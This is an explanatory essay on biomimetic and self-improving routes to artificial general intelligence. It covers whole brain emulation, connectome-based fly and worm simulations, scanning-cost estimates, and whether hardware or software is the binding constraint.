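# Biomimetic and Self-Improving Routes to Artificial General Intelligence, and the Software Bottleneck

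## The two routes, and what counts as software

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do virtually all the cognitive work a person can. No existing system clearly fits that description. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

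Proposals for building AGI mostly follow one of two routes. The biomimetic route copies the brain, either its detailed structure or its learning methods. The self-improving route relies on algorithms that design, test and adopt better versions of themselves or their successors. For both routes, there is also a dispute over whether progress depends on faster computers or better software.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who founded the software company Novamente, described a similar choice in a July 2006 talk, published as *The Role of AGI in Cybernetic Immortality* (Goertzel, 2007). He said researchers could either learn how the brain works and reproduce its processes, or build AGI from computer-science algorithms and use cognitive science only as inspiration. He thought the brain route was almost bound to work eventually, because a machine that reproduced what a brain does would have to be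 intelligent. If brains turned out to exploit quantum effects, engineers could use a quantum computer. But he believed neuroscientists did not understand higher cognition at all, and he guessed that this route would take until around 2040. The computer-science route could be faster because it did not have to wait for a map of the brain, but it could also fail outright if its designers were not clever enough. Goertzel thought it could quite possibly succeed by 2020, and that his own Novamente system might do so within five years if it got the funding and everything went right.

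The year 2020 passed without AGI. Goertzel's forecast had depended on a concerted, well-funded effort, which he said did not exist when he spoke. The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine that covered a later talk of his, reported the same condition on another of his 2006 forecasts: ten years, if we really tried. The condition partly excuses the missed date, but it also makes the forecast hard to test. Large investments did follow, mostly in neural networks, which fit neither of his descriptions well.

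### From copied brains to designs that owe biology nothing

Goertzel's two options are part of a wider range. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, sorted designs by how much they take from the brain and worked out what each would require. Whole brain emulation, which takes the most, means scanning a brain and running a simulation detailed enough to behave as the original would. It requires a lot of hardware, detailed knowledge of neurons and, Eth argued, probes small enough to observe the inside of a synapse. "Neuromorphic" AGI borrows only key features of the brain's architecture, so its builders need less detail but more understanding of why the brain works. "De novo" AGI uses algorithms that programmers devise from scratch, and Eth thought it would require only hardware and AI research.

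The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in The Conversation, divided the non-biological end further. Some researchers would derive intelligence from mathematical first principles. Others might use brute force, for example with genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate programs, keep the best scorers, vary them and repeat. Bostrom disliked both brute force and neuromorphic designs because they could succeed before their builders understood what they had built.

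The vocabulary for the brain-based route is fairly stable. *Mortal Computation* (2023) describes biomimetic intelligence research as the attempt to build intelligence by imitating or emulating natural minds and brains. The other route has no settled name. Goertzel spoke of a computer-science approach and Eth of de novo AGI, while *Paradigms of Computational Agency* (2021) uses "self-rewriting systems" for designs that can completely reprogram themselves. "Self-computing" can serve as a synonym for the self-improving route, though it doesn't seem to be an established technical term.

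These names do not mean the same thing. A program written from scratch may never alter itself, and Eth pointed out that an emulated brain could work on improving its own code. Self-improvement is tied to the non-biological end because a builder with no brain to copy needs another source of designs, and automated search is an obvious candidate.

Some researchers decline to choose between the two routes. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) recommends a "middle-up" path, on the grounds that cognition emerges from the interactions of large populations of neurons. Cataloguing the molecules in single cells would reveal as little about the brain's algorithms as inspecting single transistors reveals about what a processor is computing.

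### Birds and aeroplanes

The usual argument against copying the brain is that aeroplanes do not flap their wings. A well-known version appears in the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote that artificial flight succeeded when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. Brenden Lake and three colleagues cite it in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), although they favoured reverse-engineering human intelligence.

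The later history of aircraft partly supports this. *Biological Engineering* (2025) reports that once engineers understood the aerodynamics, they built fixed-wing aircraft far faster and larger than anything in nature. Those aircraft still hover and manoeuvre poorly compared with animals, and small flapping-wing craft are now more precise and energy-efficient.

Defenders of the brain route dispute both the history behind the flight analogy and the lesson drawn from it. Dileep George (2019), in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, observed that people learned by watching eagles soar that flight does not require flapping. He imagined a flight researcher who ignores birds, writes down a numerical objective for flight and ends up with a catapult. A catapult is useful, and for some purposes it is better than flying, but it is not flight. George thought that anyone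 trying to build AGI should likewise pay attention to how deep learning's successes differ from human intelligence.

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), a group of 27 neuroscientists and AI researchers, made the objection about aims more precise in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. They pointed out that aeronautical engineers are not trying to achieve bird-level flight, whereas many AI researchers are trying to achieve human-level intelligence. An engineer who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would do well to study birds closely.

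How well that reply holds depends on what one wants from AGI. Zador and colleagues were thinking mainly of the perceptual and motor skills that people share with other animals, and the forest is a fair comparison for those. It is a weaker comparison for purely cognitive work, because people can use a proof or a computer program that a machine reached by an unfamiliar method, much as a shipper can use a cargo plane.

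In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo used the analogy differently, to argue that the brain's complexity and efficiency do not show that advanced AI is far off. Evolution produces complex, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would do, he reasoned, so the brain would look just as mysterious if AGI were easy. A sceptic has to show both that some property of the brain is necessary for advanced AI and that engineers will not find it soon after they have large enough networks with enough training. Kokotajlo thought there was a decent argument of this kind about the brain's ability to learn from little data, though it had not convinced him. He considered flight weak evidence and wanted a survey of other inventions with counterparts in nature to learn whether flight was typical.

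Both sides of this argument can claim neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI systems. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights or parameters. Zador and colleagues trace the networks used in image recognition to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the cat's visual cortex. They also trace reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to research on animals. But in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, the writer David Brin reports Norvig's complaint that the biological name is barely pertinent and that "cascaded non-linear feedback networks" would have done as well. Goertzel answered that nobody would have built layered networks without the layered structure of the visual and auditory cortex as a model.

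Artificial neural networks resemble the brain least in how they learn. Engineers train them by backpropagation, in which a program measures the error in the network's output, works backwards layer by layer to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Such calculations would be difficult and perhaps impossible for biological tissue, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The human brain may not be such a great model* (2020). Neuroscientists have not established what the brain does instead. George Čevora (2019), in *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, attributed the similarities to designers' choices rather than shared underlying mechanisms. If so, the success of neural networks is some evidence for borrowing loosely from the brain, but hardly any for copying it closely.

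### Measuring hardware and software

In this dispute, software means everything in an AI system except the physical computers: algorithms, training methods, data and code. This includes both a cleaner set of training texts and a learning rule taken from the cortex, so someone who believes that software is the missing ingredient may favour either route.

Compute is the amount of computation available or used. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication, and its rate is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, base their estimates on Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak rate of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. They assume that the main phase of training achieves 15% to 35% of that peak. At 25% of peak, one H800 performs about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour.

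Training sets a network's weights, and inference runs the finished network. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and inference takes about two per parameter for each token the network processes. Training a network of 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A thousand H800 chips running at 25% of peak speed would finish in four weeks, for about $1.35 million at $2 per chip-hour. Generating a reply of 1,000 tokens would take about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, so training takes as much computation as generating 30 billion replies.

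FLOP are a convenient but incomplete unit, because memory and the links between chips also limit inference. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, not to train or serve a released model. Denain and Wu estimate that less than 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute went to the final training runs of released models. The figures for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, are about 12% and 23%. The remainder is an upper bound on spending on experiments, because it also covers generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often, so their share of the FLOP is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

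Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If engineers can match last year's 6 × 10²³ FLOP model with 2 × 10²³ FLOP, efficiency has tripled in a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites earlier research that found about this rate of improvement. Cheaper chips don't improve algorithmic efficiency, because they lower the price of a FLOP but not the number required. The gain also varies with model scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts an estimated 22,000-fold gain over ten years with a gain that could be as small as 20-fold for models trained on only 10¹⁶ FLOP.

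Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A lab that doubles its chips and triples its efficiency has six times the effective compute. A competitor that can't afford as many chips can compensate with more efficient algorithms. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in a single year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Closing that gap would take a more than tenfold advantage in efficiency.

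A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's error falls as compute, data and model size grow. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute. Ten times the compute then cuts this part of the error by 11%, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. The formula predicts error on a task such as guessing the next word, but not what a given reduction in error will enable a system to do.

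### When one input binds

A software bottleneck is a situation in which enough hardware for AGI exists, but the knowledge of what to run on it is missing. That knowledge is then the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits the result, so adding more hardware gains little. Similarly, a bakery with ovens for 100 loaves but flour for only 10 would double its output if it doubled its flour, but would gain nothing from more ovens.

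Effective compute is hardware multiplied by software efficiency, so a tenfold gain in either has the same effect and neither can be a bottleneck. People who believe in a software bottleneck are in effect denying that this multiplication holds all the way to AGI. They suppose that some missing idea is worth more than any affordable number of chips. Bostrom took a middle position, that massive hardware could substitute for mathematical insight to a certain extent. His extreme case, in which hardware is the only constraint, was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Programmers already know how to write code for it that would produce a superintelligence given enough computing power, but the amount needed is physically impossible.

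Kokotajlo used flight to show how a binding constraint might work. He and an assistant collected the power-to-weight ratios of historical engines and found that the Wright brothers flew around the time engines matched bird muscle. He concluded that engines determined the decade of the invention, while insight and experiment determined who made it. He allowed that a stronger engine would not have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine work, but argued that spare power lets cruder designs work, which makes a working design easier to find. The dates fit this account, but they would also fit one in which engines and the knowledge of how to control an aircraft matured together.

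Eth noted that better hardware lets AI researchers test algorithms faster, and that better algorithms can help design chips. So slow progress in software may be due to a shortage of hardware.

The views differ on three questions. The first is how much of the brain's design a builder must copy. George believed evolution had found assumptions about the world that make fast learning possible, and that AI researchers should look for them in the brain. Kokotajlo thought larger networks and longer training might make much of that search unnecessary. The second is how much computation AGI needs. Without at least a rough figure, nobody can say whether present hardware is enough. The third is whether software can improve without more hardware. Forethought, a research organisation, weighs the feedback loop of better AI systems speeding up AI research against the tendency of discoveries to get harder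 as researchers use up the easy ones. If the number of chips is fixed, the outcome would also depend on how much computing power the experiments behind each discovery need.

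## The case for emulating a brain

The case for whole brain emulation starts from Goertzel's point that a machine that reproduced what a brain does would have to be intelligent. Supporters add that its builders would not need to know why. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out this argument in detail and holds that an emulator needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. If rhythmic oscillations across thousands of neurons turn out to be essential for thought, a correct simulation of the neurons will produce them without anyone having programmed it to.

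A computer can run an algorithm that nobody has identified, so emulation replaces the problem of inventing software with problems of scanning and measurement. *Creating Intelligence* objected that a catalogue of molecules would reveal little about the brain's algorithms, but even if that is true, researchers would not need to identify those algorithms to emulate a brain. The missing data about the brain still count as software, but laboratories would collect them with microscopes and electrodes. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation therefore had a well-defined goal, whereas AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success. They conceded that researchers would still need some theory to decide which data matter and whether the emulation is right.

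### The steps of the roadmap

The work starts with a dead brain, which technicians fix chemically to preserve its structure and cut into sections tens of nanometres thick. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, can be 50 nanometres wide or less, so a microscope has to resolve details of about five nanometres, which in practice requires electron microscopy. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly's wiring diagram, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

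Programs then align the images, follow each neuron from section to section and mark the synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram. People still have to correct the programs' mistakes, though much less often than before. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fly reconstruction in 2018 took 11.2 person-hours per neuron. The later FlyWire project needed 33 person-years of proofreading for about 140,000 neurons, or roughly half an hour each.

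Next, modellers have to specify how strongly and quickly each neuron and synapse responds, and whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. For Sandberg and Bostrom, a main uncertainty was whether a scan contains enough information to do this. A computer then runs the model in small time steps, connected to a simulated body and surroundings so that it can sense and act. Finally, researchers compare the emulation's behaviour with the original animal's. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested training a snail or an insect before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation had kept the trained response.

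They expected laboratories to prove each step on small pieces of tissue, automate the whole sequence, and scale it up from worms and insects to mice, larger mammals and people. They also ranked degrees of success. A "functional" emulation produces basic brain-like activity, such as a waking or sleeping state. A "species generic" one shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species, and an "individual" one also keeps most of a particular brain's memories and skills.

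Someone who only wants AGI could stop at the species-generic stage. Scanning errors that garbled one person's memories might then be tolerable, although the machine would need an education. Errors that impaired its ability to learn would be much more serious, because it would have to acquire new knowledge and skills to do people's work.

### How much detail to copy

The Oxford workshop used a scale of eleven levels of detail. Level 1 represents the mind as functional modules, as classic AI programs did, and level 3 tracks the average activity of groups of neurons. Level 4 models neurons that fire individual electrical pulses, called spikes. Level 5 adds ion channels and the currents inside different parts of each neuron, and level 6 adds concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. The remaining levels add proteins, single molecules and, at level 11, quantum interactions.

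Each step down requires more data and computation but less theory, because physicists understand molecules better than neuroscientists understand brain regions. In an informal poll, most participants expected a level between 4 and 6 to be enough. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that the first emulations might need levels 8 or 9.

A builder can stop at one of these levels only if any finer detail that affects the outcome does so through quantities the model already tracks. Sandberg and Bostrom called this scale separation. A program that imitates an old processor can reproduce its logic and ignore the currents in its circuits, but nobody can predict the large eddies in a turbulent fluid without simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation would be infeasible if brains resembled turbulence in this respect. They cited an experiment in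 which stimulating single neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it had sensed. The result suggests that models that average over groups of neurons may omit detail that matters, but it leaves open whether single molecules matter too.

### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

By 2025 nobody had produced a simulation with the full range of behaviour of *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm that can learn to associate smells with food. The worm had looked like the easy case because it has only about 300 neurons and its connectome was published in 1986. John White and colleagues spent 15 years on that connectome, much of it tracing neurons on printed micrographs with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

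Zanichelli and colleagues describe the main attempts to simulate the worm. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, produced a virtual worm that crawls. Its simulated neurons drive the body but receive nothing back from it, so the worm cannot react to its surroundings. BAAIWorm, from 2024, adds this feedback. It models 136 of the neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and the simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does. But its developers adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms, rather than reading the strengths from the connectome.

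They had to do this because the wiring diagram leaves so much out. Researchers have electrical recordings from only a few of the worm's cell types, and many of its neurons pass on smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes. The worm also makes over 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can reach cells with no synapse between them. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time while recording the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different paths from the ones the anatomy predicted, because some bypassed the synapses. As many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age.

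This record refutes the idea that a connectome is almost a finished emulation. It is weaker evidence about larger brains, because the worm relies unusually heavily on signals outside its synapses and its neurons are hard to record while its soft body bends. Little effort has also gone into the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

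### Flies that groom and feed

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, but simulations of its brain have worked better. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map, or connectome, of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Two larger maps followed in 2026, both including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A female connectome of around 160,000 neurons appeared in *Nature* on 8 June, according to AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026). *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in *Cell* on 3 September, describes a male one. The male map took a decade to make and contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synapses, the most neurons of any brain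 map so far, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a working model in 2024, at about level 4 of the workshop's scale. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards a resting value. Incoming spikes push it up or down, and when it crosses a threshold the neuron fires and resets. The push that neuron *j* gives neuron *i* is

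w(i, j) = W × s(j) × n(i, j)

where n(i, j) is the number of synapses from *j* to *i* in the connectome and s(j) is +1 if *j* excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. The team inferred those signs from earlier predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases.

W is a single number for the whole brain, and the only one the team fitted. They chose it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second produced about 80% of the maximum firing in a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts. They then used the model to predict the effects of activating or silencing particular neurons in real flies. Its predictions were correct in 91% of 164 cases.

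One adjustable number cannot store that many correct answers, so most of the information must have come from the wiring and the signs. This is probably the best evidence for brain emulation. But the tests mostly covered feeding and antennal grooming, two well-studied responses to a direct stimulus. Unlike a real brain, which is always active, the simulated brain is inactive until stimulated. It therefore falls short even of a functional emulation, which should be able to produce a waking or sleeping state.

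In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems attached this brain model to a simulated body with 87 joints. The virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom when virtual dust collects on it, then walks on and starts eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company presented this as the first complete brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours.

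Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals to the brain model and reads the activity of a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands to the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The developers set by hand how strongly a given neuron's activity affects turning speed. The visual system is connected but has little influence on behaviour, and hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing.

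So the connectome helps determine when the fly turns, grooms or eats, and a trained program controls how it walks. Eon Systems warns that the demonstration does not prove that structure alone is enough. Shiu works on the Eon fly and is also an author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, so these accounts of the fly model's success are not independent of each other.

### Mice and people

The largest piece of mammalian brain mapped densely at this resolution is a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which the MICrONS consortium published in 2025. It holds about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a fly's brain, but 523 million synapses, roughly ten times as many as FlyWire found. It is only 0.2% of a mouse brain, and researchers have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons. The largest human equivalent is a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex with some 16,000 cells, of which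 researchers have fully proofread 104.

Two European projects tried to simulate mammalian brains before such maps existed. Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005. Ten years later his team published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. Nobody had traced the wiring of that tissue, so the team generated it from statistical rules and samples of real neurons. The simulation reproduced several activity patterns that experimenters had seen in real cortex, but it had no behaviour to compare with an animal's.

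In 2009 Markram said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union provided much of the funding for the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested against its direction in 2014, and it moved towards brain atlases and shared computing tools. The project ended without simulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues note that other groups have since used large computer clusters to run networks with simplified biology that approach human scale. These tests show that computers can handle networks of that size, but nobody has a map of the human brain's wiring to load into them.

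Newer work on human brains mostly starts from medical scans. Zhang (2026) reports in *覆盖十六个国家十八岁至百岁参与者，近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建* that an international team built "digital twin brains" of 6,986 people in 16 countries. Each twin has 90 connected regions. The team adjusted each twin's settings until its simulated MRI signal matched the person's scan at rest, and the fitted settings differed between healthy people and people with dementia. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each region stands for nearly a billion of them. The twins may be useful in medicine, but the team has yet to test whether they predict how a person's brain will change.

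A Stanford initiative plans to build a digital twin of the human brain, trained on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the twin is feasible or useful.

A system can match a brain's output without copying what produces it. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would either remember the event or report that it did not.

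### What the wiring leaves out

The central objection to emulation is that a connectome omits most of what determines a brain's behaviour. An electron microscope shows where the synapses are but reveals little about their receptors, the ion channels in the cells or the chemicals around them. A still image also does not show how the connections change with experience.

One reply is to record a brain's activity before slicing it. The MICrONS team recorded about 75,000 neurons in an awake mouse for nearly 20 hours, then imaged the same tissue. Another group recorded over 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish, covering most of its brain, for about two hours and is reconstructing that fish's connectome. With such data, modellers can look for synaptic strengths that reproduce the recorded activity.

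But many different combinations of connection strengths can produce the same activity. Stimulating neurons one by one would narrow the possibilities, and the wiring diagram makes this more practical. A fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, but only 0.01% of them, about two million, share a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that experimenters could concentrate on those pairs. This assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, which the worm experiments give some reason to doubt.

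Recording neural activity is also hard to scale to a whole brain. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, little more than 1% of the brain, at two measurements a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording of single neurons in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Imaging dead tissue avoids this problem because a laboratory can take as long as it needs.

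They therefore favour learning how structure relates to function in small animals and applying the results to larger ones. Neurons of the same type tend to behave alike, which would reduce the number of measurements needed. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), the preprint of the male fly study, sorts 166,691 neurons into 11,691 types, an average of 14 neurons per type.

Lappalainen and colleagues showed in 2024 how this might work. They modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system, using wiring mapped by electron microscopy. They estimated the missing quantities, such as the strength of a synapse between two types of cell, by training the model to detect motion in film clips. The trained model reproduced known responses of the fly's motion-sensing neurons, and its success depended strongly on having the correct wiring and the correct sign (excitatory or inhibitory)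 for each connection.

This result is impressive, but it weakens the original argument for emulation. Lappalainen's team could fill in the missing numbers because they already knew what the circuit was for. Nobody can write a comparable training objective for most of the human cortex, and writing one would require the kind of theory that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

Expansion microscopy offers a more direct way to study chemical signalling. Researchers infuse tissue with a gel that swells, so that fine structures and labelled proteins become visible under an ordinary light microscope. They have expanded fly brain tissue more than fortyfold. The method could eventually show which receptors sit at each synapse, but it would have to cover many molecules. Studies of the mouse brain have identified 500 to 850 peptides, about half of them classical neuropeptides, and researchers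 can track only a few in a living animal.

Brain emulation researchers have made the least progress on learning rules, which describe how connections between neurons change. If each type of synapse has its own rule, experiments on a sample of each type could reveal the rule for the rest. But Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial data on how connections change in young zebrafish, one of the most accessible animals to study, and the main fly models do not learn while running. An AGI would need to learn, though an emulation for medical research might not.

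### From fly to mouse to human

The cost of scanning grows faster than the number of neurons, because mammalian neurons have longer and more elaborate branches. The estimates below assume an image with cubic pixels 10 nanometres wide and two bytes per pixel. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of recent zebrafish reconstructions at roughly $100 per neuron. A young zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons in 0.08 cubic millimetres of brain, so this comes to about $125 million per cubic millimetre.

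| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume (mm³) | 0.04 | 450 | 1.2 million |
| Image data | 80 terabytes | 0.9 million terabytes | 2.4 billion terabytes |
| Data per neuron | 0.6 gigabytes | 13 gigabytes | 28 gigabytes |
| Cost at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Cost at $125 million per mm³ | $5 million | $56 billion | $150 trillion |

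A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain, but imaging it takes about 11,000 times as much data. The cost estimates are rough, and those based on volume are probably the better guide for mammals, since a microscope has to image the whole brain regardless of how many neurons it contains.

The price has already fallen 165-fold from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome, mainly because of faster microscopes and AI programs that trace neurons. Another 165-fold fall would reduce the volume-based cost to about $340 million for a mouse and $900 billion for a human. The best compression methods shrink the images up to 128-fold, which would reduce storage for the human data to about 19 million terabytes.

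Computing power is a smaller obstacle, at least for the mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model with simple neurons would need around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about a tenth of the peak rate of one H800 chip. However, the model would need one to two terabytes of memory, which would have to be spread over several chips.

A builder would have to scan only one human brain, because the resulting software could be copied cheaply. But these prices cover only the wiring, not the recordings, protein labels and learning experiments needed to make an emulation run like a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that extra money would speed up scanning and computing fairly easily but would do much less to fill gaps in neuroscience.

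## The case for borrowing the brain's learning methods

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, doubts that neuroscientists will fill those gaps soon, even for a worm, but he does not think AGI depends on it. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he separates what a circuit does from how its cells do it. In crustaceans, for example, about thirty neurons produce a steady rhythm for the stomach. Researchers have the complete wiring diagram and have studied these neurons for decades, but they still can't fully explain how the rhythm arises, even though a programmer can write a rhythm in one line of code.

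Byrnes expects biological mechanisms to be messy because evolution uses whatever works. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit worked with only 37 logic gates, seemingly too few, by exploiting electrical side effects, and it ran differently on supposedly identical chips. Neurons have many more side effects for evolution to exploit. But animals survive by taking advantage of regularities in their surroundings, so Byrnes reasons that anything useful a neural circuit does must be explainable by those regularities. Whoever finds the explanation can write ordinary code that does the same thing.

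He is most confident of this for the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which handles most complex thought. He suspects that human intelligence is easier to reproduce than the nervous system of a 100-neuron worm, because engineers know which human abilities they want, but any quirk of a worm's neuron could be an accident or an adaptation to something that happens once in five generations.

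Byrnes admits that his optimism is partly a gut feeling. His argument is weakest where it assumes that a useful function must also be simple enough to write down. Artificial neural networks give some reason to doubt this, since engineers can state a network's training objective in one line but usually can't explain the calculations it has learned. But the engineers only had to write the program that learned those calculations, so Byrnes's argument works best if most of the brain's abilities also come from learning.

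### A learner and its teacher

Byrnes holds that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, "learns from scratch". In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, which he revised in January 2026, he explains that these regions start out producing random, useless signals and improve only with experience. The genome still supplies their learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns, so they are not blank slates.

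The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. Byrnes calls it the steering subsystem because it sends the learning regions rewards and other training signals that guide what they learn. He argues in *Two subsystems* that a squirrel's cortex and a person's may run similar algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts while the person's rewards social status.

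Findings from ferrets and mice fit this division. In 2000 Jitendra Sharma and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That tissue developed features of visual cortex and let the animals see, though less sharply than usual. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if the steering regions contain many specialised circuits and the cortex repeats a general-purpose one.

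Evidence from newborns is harder to interpret. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control a baby's movements at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. But a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn, and researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue.

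The theory also has to explain how fixed instincts can respond to ideas that did not exist when those instincts evolved. Suppose a baby flinches when something small and dark scuttles towards it. Byrnes proposes that part of the learning subsystem, which he calls a Thought Assessor, learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. It strengthens connections from neurons whose activity helps the prediction and weakens the rest. Neurons that represent spiders become good predictors, and later the word "spider" can trigger the same response even when no spider is present. The genome therefore only needs to provide the flinch and a way to learn what precedes it, without specifying which neurons will come to represent spiders.

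Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, builds on this account in *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, published in Asterisk. He argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but have neglected training signals. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token, whereas evolution may have given different brain areas many different objectives and switched them on at different ages. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, each sending signals to its own part of the fly's learning centre, which suggests that multiple training signals evolved early. Marblestone concedes that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated.

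AGI may not need most of these signals. Byrnes thinks curiosity is plausibly essential, perhaps along with an innate tendency to pay attention to people, language and technology. He thinks a system could probably do without such drives once it has learned enough. Marblestone similarly conceded in Dwarkesh Patel's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025) that language models have learned language without the eye contact and social instincts that help babies do so. The full set of human drives may therefore matter more for making an AI system kind than capable.

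The NeuroAI programme of Anthony Zador and colleagues puts more weight on what animals can do without much learning. Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour comes from wiring specified in the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. He and his colleagues later proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must match the real one's skill at moving through and acting on its surroundings. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. They also called for shared virtual environments and for researchers trained in both fields. Their programme and Byrnes's lead to different priorities because, if Zador is right about animals, copying the cortex's learning rule would leave out much of what makes a young animal competent.

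### Words heard and words read

A child has heard about 100 million words by the age of 12, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026). Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens. At two tokens per word, the ratio used in *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), that is 7.5 trillion words, or about 75,000 times as many as the child has heard.

This comparison makes the child look extraordinarily sample-efficient, meaning able to learn a lot from few examples, but it leaves out what the child sees. The same essay estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information per second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the 200 million seconds a 12-year-old has been awake. Forty trillion tokens of text, among the largest amounts that developers of open models have reported, contain about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits at four bits per token. By this measure, the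 child has taken in 15 times as much information as a model trained on that text.

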